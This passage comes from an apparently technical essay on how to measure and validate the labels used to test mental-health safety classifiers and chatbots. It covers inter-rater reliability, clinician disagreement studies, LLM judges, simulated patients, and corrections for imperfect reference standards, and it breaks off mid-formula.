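The terms oᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ are the observed and expected shares of items that one rater puts in level i and the other in level j. With quadratic weights, wᵢⱼ = (i − j)², so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

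Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all ratings. Researchers often require an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat anything below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

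ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

This version measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one rater is stricter than another. A "consistency" version leaves out the variance between raters. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen explain in *Intraclass correlation* (2019) that a consistency ICC higher than the absolute-agreement ICC indicates systematic differences between raters.

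### High agreement on rare cases

In MindGuard, three psychologists gave the same label to 94.4% of the 1,134 user messages, yet alpha was only 0.57. Farinhas and colleagues call the agreement high and say alpha is lower because unsafe messages are rare. Rarity does lower alpha, as in the example above, but the psychologists also disagreed about many of the messages that matter most.

Only 42 messages were labelled unsafe, while the psychologists disagreed on about 63. If we assume just two labels, safe and unsafe, the published figures imply that all three psychologists flagged about 25 messages, two flagged about 17, and one flagged about 46. The final label follows the majority, so those 46 messages count as safe. A more cautious developer could label a message unsafe if any psychologist flagged it, which would raise the share of unsafe messages from 3.7% to about 8%.

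Kappa and alpha can also understate agreement when almost every answer is the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but a multi-rater version of kappa was only 0.027. An auditor should therefore report the counts for each label alongside the statistic.

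### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Clinicians can also judge what a chatbot writes. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, addiction and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After practising with the rating scales in a 90-minute session, three psychiatrists independently rated every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

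| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

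By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor agreement, so one psychiatrist's score on any of the factors is a poor guide to another's. Agreement is among the lowest on the two harm factors, which matter most for safety.

The alpha for boundaries is −0.203. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. This is true of the overall level of the scores, but the ICC is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists did not rank the replies in opposite orders. A difference in level alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they disagree on every reply, whereas two ratings picked at random from the pool would match half the time, so alpha is close to −1. The other three negative alphas are indistinguishable from zero.

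Disagreement was among the highest for replies about suicide and self-harm. The three scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The abstract states that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but the paper's figure for hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is modest, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256 points. Still, seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

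Agreement also depended on the chatbot. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.921 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.758 for Grok-4's. A reliability figure based on one model's replies may therefore not apply to another's.

### Three approaches to a good reply

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked whether a reply could hurt someone. If it couldn't, A usually rated it well, even if it offered little help. Psychiatrist B cared most about engagement, because a safe but cold reply might make the person close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and social circumstances, and thought a reply suited to one community could be completely wrong for another.

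The clinicians differed most on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree because they hold different values, which better measurement can't resolve. That is probably part of the explanation, but the rubric also contributed. It defines a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role plus a recommendation of professional care when needed, and a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor but never says it comes from an AI fits half of each definition. If the rubric had asked separately whether the reply says it comes from an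 AI and whether it recommends professional care, A and C might have agreed on both answers and disagreed only about whether a disclaimer is necessary.

Other results also cast doubt on the idea that the three psychiatrists each took a consistent approach. C's harm scores averaged more than 4.7, and a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least danger, unless C read the scale backwards. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished the two. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

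Finally, the task left out information that clinicians normally have. B pointed out that raters had to imagine who would receive a reply, and that two raters might imagine different people. A developer can reduce this problem by giving every rater the same description of the user.

### Why other clinicians agreed more

Krishnan and colleagues report nearly perfect agreement on the severity of posts from r/SuicideWatch. Three psychiatrists, including the one who wrote the rubric, independently labelled 20 posts without any joint training. The weighted kappas for the three pairs were between 0.938 and 0.957. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, and never by more than one level.

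Kappa with quadratic weights is almost the same quantity as the absolute-agreement ICC, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the contrast with Jafari's study. But the weighted kappa does make the agreement look better than an unweighted kappa would. If the 20 posts had the same mix of levels as the full benchmark, two or three disagreements would give an unweighted kappa of about 0.79 to 0.86.

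The main reason is probably that the psychiatrists answered different questions in the two tasks. To grade a post, they had to decide what the writer had disclosed, and the rubric lists concrete signs, such as a suicide note, that settle many cases. To judge a chatbot's reply, they had to predict its effect on an unknown person and decide what a chatbot ought to do.

The ICC also depends on how much the items differ from one another. Suppose rater differences and random error together contribute a variance of 0.6. If the variance between items is 2, the ICC is 2/2.6, or 0.77. If it is only 0.2, the ICC falls to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, although the raters disagree by just as much. The r/SuicideWatch posts ranged from concern for a friend to attempts in progress, while most of the chatbot replies were probably reasonably good.

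The raters also differed. Krishnan's three psychiatrists worked in the same hospital department, while Jafari and colleagues chose raters for their different specialties and outlooks. Twenty posts is also a very small sample. If two raters agree exactly on 17, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement is about 62% to 97%. A random sample of 20 would contain only about two posts at the Ideation level, where the classifiers performed worst.

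A third project suggests that clinicians can agree about chatbots' replies if the questions are specific enough. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians with little training rated how chatbots handled simulated users, some of them suicidal. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The team then revised the rubric. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six trained clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, which determined ratings on five dimensions, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

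The later paper reports that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, but this counts every rating on which the three were not unanimous. Clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 pairs, or 17%, which is the figure comparable to the earlier 57%. The rubric, the training, the clinicians and the conversations all changed, so we can't tell which change caused the difference. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations.

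In 27.5% of the remaining disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another "High Potential for Harm". The scoring rule makes such disagreements more likely because the most serious problem on a dimension determines its rating, so one answer on the form can change the rating from best to worst.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Well before these studies, researchers had found good agreement among experts rating suicide risk from Reddit posts. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes the labelling of the University of Maryland data. Four experts in suicide assessment read the r/SuicideWatch posts of 245 users and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. The average alpha between pairs of experts was 0.81.

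Two of the experts received only the four category descriptions, while the other two also received detailed instructions about thoughts, feelings, access to means and personal circumstances. Alpha was 0.837 for the pair with detailed instructions and 0.768 for the other pair. Shing and colleagues see this as evidence that the detailed instructions helped. That is plausible, but with two people in each group, the difference could easily be due to the individuals.

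Crowdworkers also received the long instructions and had to pass a test on seven clear examples, but their alpha was only 0.554. The table compares the crowdworkers' combined label for each user with the experts' combined label.

| Experts' label | Users | Crowd rated lower | Crowd agreed | Crowd rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | – | 29 | 7 |
| Low | 50 | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| Moderate | 115 | 17 | 47 | 51 |
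| Severe | 44 | 10 | 34 | – |

The crowd matched the experts for only 123 of the 245 users. It rated 84 users too high and 38 too low. It found 34 of the 44 severe cases (77% recall), but it rated 96 users severe, so its precision was only 35%. This could be acceptable if a clinician reviews every "severe" label, but a classifier trained directly on the crowd's labels would probably learn to overstate risk. Non-experts don't always overstate risk, however. Shing and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which novices tended to miss mild distress that an expert had noticed.

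### What to do when experts disagree

Developers usually adjudicate, meaning that a vote, a discussion or another expert decides the final label. This works well for oversights and for cases that a written rule can settle. If one clinician missed the sentence in which a user mentions buying pills, the others can point to it. Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists, and that long discussions may produce conformity. Their objection is reasonable for questions such as whether every reply needs a disclaimer, because the final label may only show who was more persuasive. An auditor should keep the original ratings and record the reason for each decision.

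Shing and colleagues used a statistical model to combine their experts' labels. The model estimates each rater's typical errors and gives more weight to reliable raters. It assumes that each user has one true label, so it would count disagreement from a minority of raters with different values as error.

A developer can instead keep the distribution of ratings. A message that one of three psychologists flagged would then get a label of 1/3 instead of 0, and the classifier would learn to predict what share of clinicians would be concerned. Three raters give only a very rough estimate of this share. Even if the profession were evenly split on a message, three randomly chosen clinicians would all agree a quarter of the time.

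Developers could also model each approach separately. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start, so that the developer can label their ratings by approach. They also point to jury learning, in which a model predicts how different people would rate a text and the developer chooses whose predicted ratings count. Modelling an approach requires several raters who share it, because with only one, as in Jafari's study, the model can't distinguish the approach from the individual rater. The developer also still has to choose which approach to use. A crisis line might reasonably choose the safety-first approach, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether its next user will be in crisis or just curious.

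Finally, software can send disputed cases to a person. This avoids forcing an answer where experts are divided, but it requires predicting which new messages experts would dispute and having enough staff to review those messages. The psychologists disagreed on 5.6% of MindGuard's messages. If disagreements were independent across messages, about 62% of 17-message conversations would contain at least one. The true figure is probably lower because disputed messages are likely to cluster in the same conversations, but the workload could still be heavy.

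### Whether more raters would help

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari argues that averaging the scores of "3, 10, or 1,000" disagreeing experts doesn't reveal the ground truth. According to the article, the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and the psychiatrists' ratings were almost evenly split, though it gives no figures for the split. This suggests that the disagreement among the original three experts was not unusual.

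We can test part of the claim with the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k similar raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The table applies this to two of the factors in Jafari's study.

| Raters | Boundaries | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Adding raters makes the average score much more stable. With 1,000 psychiatrists, individual oversights and quirks would mostly cancel out, and a second group of 1,000 would produce nearly the same average scores.

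The average of clinicians' scores can be stable and still be a score that none of them would give. If half of psychiatrists think a reply without a disclaimer deserves a 2 and the other half a 4, a larger panel will only show more precisely that the average is 3.

A larger panel would at least show that there are two camps and how big each one is, which a panel of three can't. Psychiatrist C might represent half the profession or a small minority. If only 10% of psychiatrists shared C's view, a random panel of three would still include at least one of them 27% of the time.

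Jafari's claim therefore holds for disagreements about values but not for all disagreement. More raters reduce random error and give a better estimate of how opinion is divided, but the developer still has to choose and defend the standard the chatbot should meet. A larger panel of psychiatrists would also still leave out patients and their families, who may have different views about what makes a good reply.

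### Why agreement does not prove validity

Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score with reliability r can't correlate with anything else more strongly than √r, except by chance. One psychiatrist's boundaries score had a reliability of 0.087, so it could correlate at most about 0.29 with even a perfect measure of good boundaries.

High reliability removes this limit but doesn't show that the judgements are correct. Clinicians who read the same post lack the same information and often have the same training, so they can all make the same mistake. If a man hides his plan to kill himself behind a complaint about work, three psychiatrists may correctly agree that he has disclosed no risk but miss the danger he is in. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only slightly better than chance.

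Training can also raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, because raters can learn the same convention whether or not it is right. Krishnan and colleagues therefore skipped joint practice to find out whether psychiatrists could apply the rubric from its text alone. In a related study of image safety, *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images, and found that the guidelines influenced both which images raters flagged and how they justified flagging them.

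Each simulated user in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* had a scripted level of suicide risk, which allows a limited check of clinicians' ratings against something other than another clinician's opinion. The ratings matched the script 72% of the time, and 53 of the 59 that didn't match were too low. The simulation may have caused some of these mismatches, since a language model can fail to express the risk it has been told to portray. But real people also hide suicidal thoughts, and clinicians who have only the text will tend to miss them.

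## Using language models to write or check the labels

Clinicians can't read every message needed to train a classifier, so developers increasingly use a language model to label the messages, and often use another to write them. *SynSym* (2026), a method for generating descriptions of psychiatric symptoms, gives a common reason for generating text: mental health data contain private details and are hard to collect in large amounts. Simulation also produces examples of rare emergencies on demand, as well as conversations between users and chatbots, which forum posts lack. Unlike a forum label or a keyword, an LLM judge can distinguish a bereaved sister's message from a suicidal man's.

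The judge's label is still a proxy, because it records only one model's reading of a text. A simulated patient has no state of mind to assess in an interview and no later outcome to check, so people can judge only what the text expresses. An auditor therefore needs the same label history and relabelled sample as for a forum dataset, plus a test on text from real users.

### How MindGuard got its training labels

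Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard, the set of guardrails for mental health chatbots mentioned earlier, entirely on simulated conversations. They wrote roughly 300 scenarios with input from clinicians, each describing a patient's background, way of talking and risk over the course of the conversation. In one, a lonely person makes small talk for five messages, wonders in the next two whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and in the eighth first mentions wanting to kill themselves.

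GLM-4.6, a language model from Z.ai, played the patients. Two proprietary models trained for mental health conversations played the clinician, without access to the scenario. GLM-4.6 also labelled the messages in each conversation five times, and the majority label went into the training data. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, of which 62% were safe, 21% showed a risk of self-harm and 17% a risk of harm to others.

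The judge received all of a user's messages at once, as a numbered list, whereas the finished classifier must classify each message as it arrives, without the later ones. Farinhas and colleagues gave the judge this extra context deliberately to get better labels, and it probably helps with ambiguous messages. For example, a later message may show whether "I've got everything sorted for Friday" refers to a holiday or a suicide.

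But the classifier can't use the later message. It can only learn how often similar messages turned out to be dangerous in the training conversations:

P(label "unsafe" | past) = Σ P(future | past) × P(label "unsafe" | past, future)

The sum is over the possible continuations of the conversation. In a simulation, the people who write the scenarios largely determine how likely each continuation is. Suppose the Friday message leads to a suicide plan in 60% of the simulated conversations that contain it but in only 2% of real ones, and the judge labels the message unsafe whenever a plan follows. The classifier will then learn to score the message at about 0.6. Labels assigned this way reflect how often a plan follows the message in the simulation rather than what the user has disclosed.

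The judge's instructions are to label each message based on its own content, which limits this problem. Farinhas and colleagues don't report how often later messages changed a label. They could find out by running the judge on a sample with and without the later messages and having clinicians review every label that changes. The numbered list also seems to omit the chatbot's messages. If so, the judge had less context than the classifier for a reply such as "Yes, most nights".

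### MindGuard's results on psychologists' labels

Farinhas and colleagues tested the classifiers on the 1,134 messages that psychologists had labelled without seeing what came next. Agreement with these labels is much better evidence than agreement with GLM-4.6. The table compares two sizes of MindGuard with Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy. The counts use each system's default output.

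| System | AUC | Self-harm messages found (of 20) | Harm-to-others messages found (of 22) | False alarms (of 1,092 safe messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 15 | 15 | 17 |

MindGuard's AUC of 0.982 is excellent, but it is based on only 42 unsafe messages from 17 conversations. An approximate 95% confidence interval, which ignores this clustering, runs from 0.95 to almost 1, so the lead over Llama Guard may be due to chance. MindGuard found 15 of the 20 self-harm messages, a recall of 75% with an interval of 51% to 91%. The much larger gpt-oss-safeguard found just as many after receiving the category definitions and eight examples. MindGuard's clearest advantage at these settings is in detecting threats and abuse.

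A second experiment is less independent because the same model, GLM-4.6, labelled the training data, powered the chatbot and scored the outcome. Farinhas and colleagues connected the smaller MindGuard classifier to the chatbot and simulated patients who revealed a crisis partway through the conversation. The share of conversations in which the chatbot carried on without a safety response fell from 25.1% to 7.6%. Two other chatbots also improved, but GLM-4.6 scored those responses too.

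### What simulated patients leave out

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sets of counselling conversations, including real chats with trained peer supporters. The help-seeker's mood stayed in one category (positive, neutral or negative) throughout fewer than 1% of the real chats, compared with 44% of the conversations in a set where separate models played patient and counsellor, as in MindGuard. Other simulated patients recovered at a fairly predictable pace.

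The simulated patients also responded less to what the counsellor did. Gong and colleagues measured how much knowing the counsellor's strategy helps predict the patient's next emotional state, beyond what the current state already predicts. This was 0.039 bits in the real chats and 0.007 in conversations written by GPT-4o. Instructions to make patients more responsive raised it only to 0.013. A language model labelled the emotions and strategies behind these figures, and the reliability check compared its emotion labels with those of two other models. The finding therefore depends partly on model-written labels, although the gap is large.

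*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) likewise found that simulated patients hedged more than real users and stayed emotionally stable where real users' feelings shifted.

A classifier trained on simulated patients may learn the schedule on which they disclose suicidal thoughts. A real user may admit to such thoughts because the chatbot asked, or say nothing more after a clumsy reply. But if simulated patients always start with small talk, the classifier can learn that early messages are safe. An auditor can test for this by deleting the small talk, so that the disclosure becomes the first message, and checking whether the classifier's score stays high.

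A scenario is also an unreliable source of labels, since the model may not act it out as written. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians' ratings of how openly simulated users disclosed their risk matched the scenario only 36.5% of the time. Most mismatches were by one level, but labels taken from the scenario would still often be wrong. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, instead selected conversations by what the transcripts showed. It also compared the simulated users' language with 1,151 messages from real users of another AI system.

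### Verily's crisis filter

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from the health technology company Verily, a prompted language model that detects crises such as suicide, psychosis, abuse and eating disorders. The researchers tested it on 1,800 simulated messages written by language models, half of them crises. Two clinicians labelled each message. The filter found 891 of the 900 crises, a recall of 0.990. It wrongly flagged seven of the 900 other messages, so its specificity, the share of non-crises it correctly left unflagged, was 0.992.

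The task was easy on these messages because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and the non-crisis messages concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. A classifier could do well by separating mental health from health administration. The clinicians' kappa of 0.99 also suggests that few messages were ambiguous.

The second test used 794 messages from a later version of Nvidia's Aegis dataset. Half of them were again crises, but this time people had written the messages, and the negatives came from a subset about suicide and self-harm.

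| Verily's filter | Recall | Specificity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's simulated messages | 0.990 | 0.992 | 7 of 900 |
| Aegis messages | 0.982 | 0.859 | 56 of 397 |

Recall hardly changed, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. The Aegis result shows that the filter can recognise crises in text that Verily's models didn't write, and that its near-perfect specificity depended on easy negatives. It doesn't show how the filter performs with patients, because none of the messages came from real users in a health service.

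Comparisons with competing products also differed between the datasets. OpenAI's moderation model detected 42% of the crises in Verily's messages and 88% of those in Aegis. The first figure is low largely because the two products cover different constructs. OpenAI's model detected 92% of Verily's messages about violence but 10% of those about neglect, which isn't one of its categories. On the Aegis messages, Verily's filter had higher recall than both competitors but not significantly higher specificity.

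Verily funded the study, and eight of the nine authors report working for the company and owning shares in it. Those eight include both clinicians who labelled the simulated messages. One of the two, the lead author, also designed the study and labelled the Aegis messages with a psychiatrist who reports no such ties. Together they changed 55 of the 794 original labels. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, but clinicians with no stake in the product should repeat the labelling without seeing the filter's output.

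### The Ash audit

Real conversations avoid many of these problems, but there are too many for clinicians to read them all. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, and used an LLM judge to choose which ones clinicians would read. Four of the paper's six authors work at Slingshot AI.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier can display a banner with a crisis line. The audit looked for conversations in which someone was at risk of suicide or self-injury and neither safeguard worked. The judge went through every conversation four times. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged and the classifier had missed.

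| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier, so not read | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Risk confirmed, no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

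In the audit, even if all 456 conversations that both systems flagged involved real risk, the classifier missed 80 of 536 known cases, or 15%. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80. In one of the other three, the only sign of risk was the abbreviation "SH", for self-harm, in the user's last message.

Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by the 800 conversations the judge flagged to get 0.38%. A false-negative rate is normally a share of true cases, and the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 344 conversations they received. At most 536 of the 800 can therefore be true cases, so the rate among them is at least 0.56%. If few of the 456 unread conversations involved real risk, it could be closer to 3.8%.

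The more important gap is the 19,200 conversations the judge did not flag. If the judge and the classifier both missed someone's risk, no psychologist read the conversation, and any failure by the chatbot went uncounted. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound. Strictly, that is true only of the number of failures, which could be higher than three but not lower. The rate could be below 0.38% if the judge overlooked hundreds of cases that the safeguards handled well. Finding no failures in December is weak evidence of improvement, because the stricter rule excluded conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice.

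The judge is likely to miss some cases because of its instructions. They exclude urges to self-harm that the user is resisting with coping strategies. In most cases they also exclude someone who wishes to be dead but denies any intention to act and is seeking help, although that person would be at level 1 under the chatbot definition set out earlier. At one point the prompt states that the detection system had not flagged the conversation. This was false for at least 456 conversations and could have made the judge less likely to flag others.

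Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would correct the estimate. Suppose psychologists read 1,000 of the 19,200 and find two people at risk who received no crisis resources. That suggests about 38 such failures among the unflagged conversations, which raises the total from three to about 41. If they find none, there could still be as many as about 58 among the unflagged conversations. They could narrow the range by reading extra conversations that the judge flagged once or twice, or that contain indirect language, and weighting the results as in re-annotation. Part of the sample would still need to be random.

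In the same paper, a judge's label changes its meaning. In a separate test, GPT-4o recorded whether chatbots directly answered 30 questions about suicide. The abstract includes Ash's rate of direct answers, 11.27%, in a range for "enabling or harmful content". But one of the questions was a request for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts, and Ash answered it directly 93% of the time, which is probably what a clinician would want.

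### A test for circular validation

Validation is circular if the same judge supplies both a classifier's training labels and the evidence for its accuracy. Agreement between the classifier and the judge mainly shows that the classifier learned to reproduce the judge's labels. In the Bluesky study, a classifier agreed closely with Llama's labels even though those labels agreed poorly with people's.

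Using a different judge for the test helps less than it might seem, because LLM judges tend to make some of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those in its own model family, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different type of judge model made many of the same errors.

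To test for circularity, an auditor needs texts that people have labelled without seeing any model's answer. The auditor scores both the judge and the classifier against these labels, then counts how often both are wrong about the same text.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Judge misses | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

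The classifier's recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%. If the judge's labels were the reference, only the first row would count as true cases, and recall would appear to be 145 out of 160, or 91%. The two systems miss 35 of the same messages. If their errors were independent, they would share about 40 × 50 / 200 = 10 misses, and recall measured against the judge's labels would be 75%, the correct figure. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, they would share about 17 misses, and recall would appear to be 79%.

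The 35 shared misses in the table suggest that the classifier learned the judge's mistakes, so the developer should revise the judge's instructions or have people relabel similar training messages. The judge labeled the other 15 correctly, so those errors more likely come from the classifier's training or from a lack of similar examples. An auditor should make the same table for false alarms.

The human labels used to test a language model judge have to be ones that weren't used to develop it. Stamatis and colleagues sensibly refined their judge by comparing it with psychologists' ratings, but those ratings can't then serve as an independent test of the judge.

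### When model labels are adequate

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared LLM judges directly with clinicians. The main judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at an alpha of 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' 0.77 with one another. A consensus is more stable than one person's rating, so the fairer comparison is the alpha of 0.76 when the judge was counted as one more rater. By this measure, the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

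The four judges tested caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. Each judge also gave nearly the same ratings when run five times, with alphas of at least 0.92. Therefore, if a judge is consistently wrong, running it several times and taking a majority vote, as in MindGuard, removes little error. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to certify that a chatbot rarely causes serious harm.

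Model labels seem adequate for training a classifier, or for estimating its performance, under these conditions:

- **The judge follows the written definition.** Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their ratings when a safety definition conflicted with their existing tendencies. A developer can check this with cases on which two definitions differ, such as a suicide attempt ten years ago.
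- **People have checked the judge on text from the setting where the classifier will work.** The check should cover texts the judge did not flag, and recall should be high enough in every important category, even at the lower end of its confidence interval. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm, which an overall average can hide.
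- **The judge's errors are small enough for the intended use.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes how to include a judge's true and false positive rates in an estimate of a system's performance. This can correct an overall rate, but it can't identify which individual labels are wrong.
- **The final test uses people's labels.** The developer should repeat the check whenever the judge model, its prompt or the users change.

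The conditions are easier to meet for a question such as whether a reply contains a crisis line number, because anyone can check the answer by reading the text.

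## Calculating real accuracy and matching the reference to the claim

Clinicians, hospital records and LLM judges are all sometimes wrong, so a classifier's score against any of them reflects their errors as well as its own. The score can be far lower or far higher than the classifier's real accuracy.

### Scoring against an imperfect reference

Suppose 5% of messages come from people at risk, and a classifier and a reference standard, such as a panel of annotators, each have a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among messages with the same true status, an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other. The table shows the expected result for 40,000 messages.

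| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,620 | 95 | 1,715 |
| Only the reference flags | 180 | 1,805 | 1,985 |
| Only the classifier flags | 180 | 1,805 | 1,985 |
| Neither flags | 20 | 34,295 | 34,315 |
| Total | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

The reference labels 3,700 messages "at risk", and the classifier flags 1,715 of them. Its apparent recall is therefore about 46%, although its true recall is 90%. In 1,805 of the 1,985 apparent misses, the classifier is right and the reference is wrong.

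The classifier flags the reference's correct positives at the rate of its recall, and the reference's mistaken positives at the rate of its false alarms. If p is the reference's own precision, then

apparent recall = p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

Here p is 1,800 / 3,700, or 49%, so even a perfect classifier would have an apparent recall of 49%. When cases are rare, a developer gains most by reducing the reference's false alarms. If the reference caught every case but still wrongly flagged 5% of the other messages, the classifier's apparent recall would rise from 46% to 49%. If the reference still missed 10% of cases but wrongly flagged only 1% of the other messages, apparent recall would rise to 75%.

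Circular validation instead inflates a classifier's scores. A classifier that copies every label in the reference, including the wrong ones, appears to have perfect recall, specificity and precision, but its true recall is still 90% and more than half of its flags are false alarms. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore score 46% and 100% on the same test.

### Latent-class methods

Medical researchers have the same problem when there is no perfect test for a disease. Latent-class methods treat each person's true status as unobserved, or latent, and estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often they agree.

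Suppose a classifier, a clinician and a questionnaire each give a yes-or-no answer for the same people. If their errors are independent, the share of people for whom all three answer "yes" is

π × r₁r₂r₃ + (1 − π) × f₁f₂f₃,

where π is the base rate, r₁ to r₃ are the recalls and f₁ to f₃ are the false alarm rates. Similar expressions give the shares for the other seven combinations of answers. There are seven unknowns, and because the eight shares add up to 1, the data supply seven independent numbers. Software can then search for the values that best reproduce the observed shares. Swapping "at risk" and "not at risk" throughout fits the data equally well, so researchers also have to assume that the tests are better than chance.

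Using two tests in one population gives only three numbers for estimating five unknowns. The Hui–Walter method solves this by using both tests in two populations with different base rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. It assumes that each test's accuracy is the same in both populations, which is doubtful for text classifiers because their performance often drops on a new platform.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the three measures are a classifier, an LLM judge that makes exactly the same errors, and a clinician who is equally accurate but errs independently. With the numbers from the table, a latent-class model would estimate that the classifier and the judge are perfect and that the clinician's recall is 46%. These estimates reproduce the data exactly, so checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers can allow for shared errors,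 but only if they have more measures or outside information about the accuracy of at least one.

The latent class may also differ from the intended construct, because it is whatever best explains the agreement among the measures. If all three measures detect suicide as a topic, the method will estimate how well they detect the topic. The method is most useful when the measures work differently, as a text classifier, a questionnaire and an interview do.

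### Precision at realistic base rates

Even with a perfect reference, a developer has to recalculate precision for the base rate where the classifier will work:

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false alarm rate),

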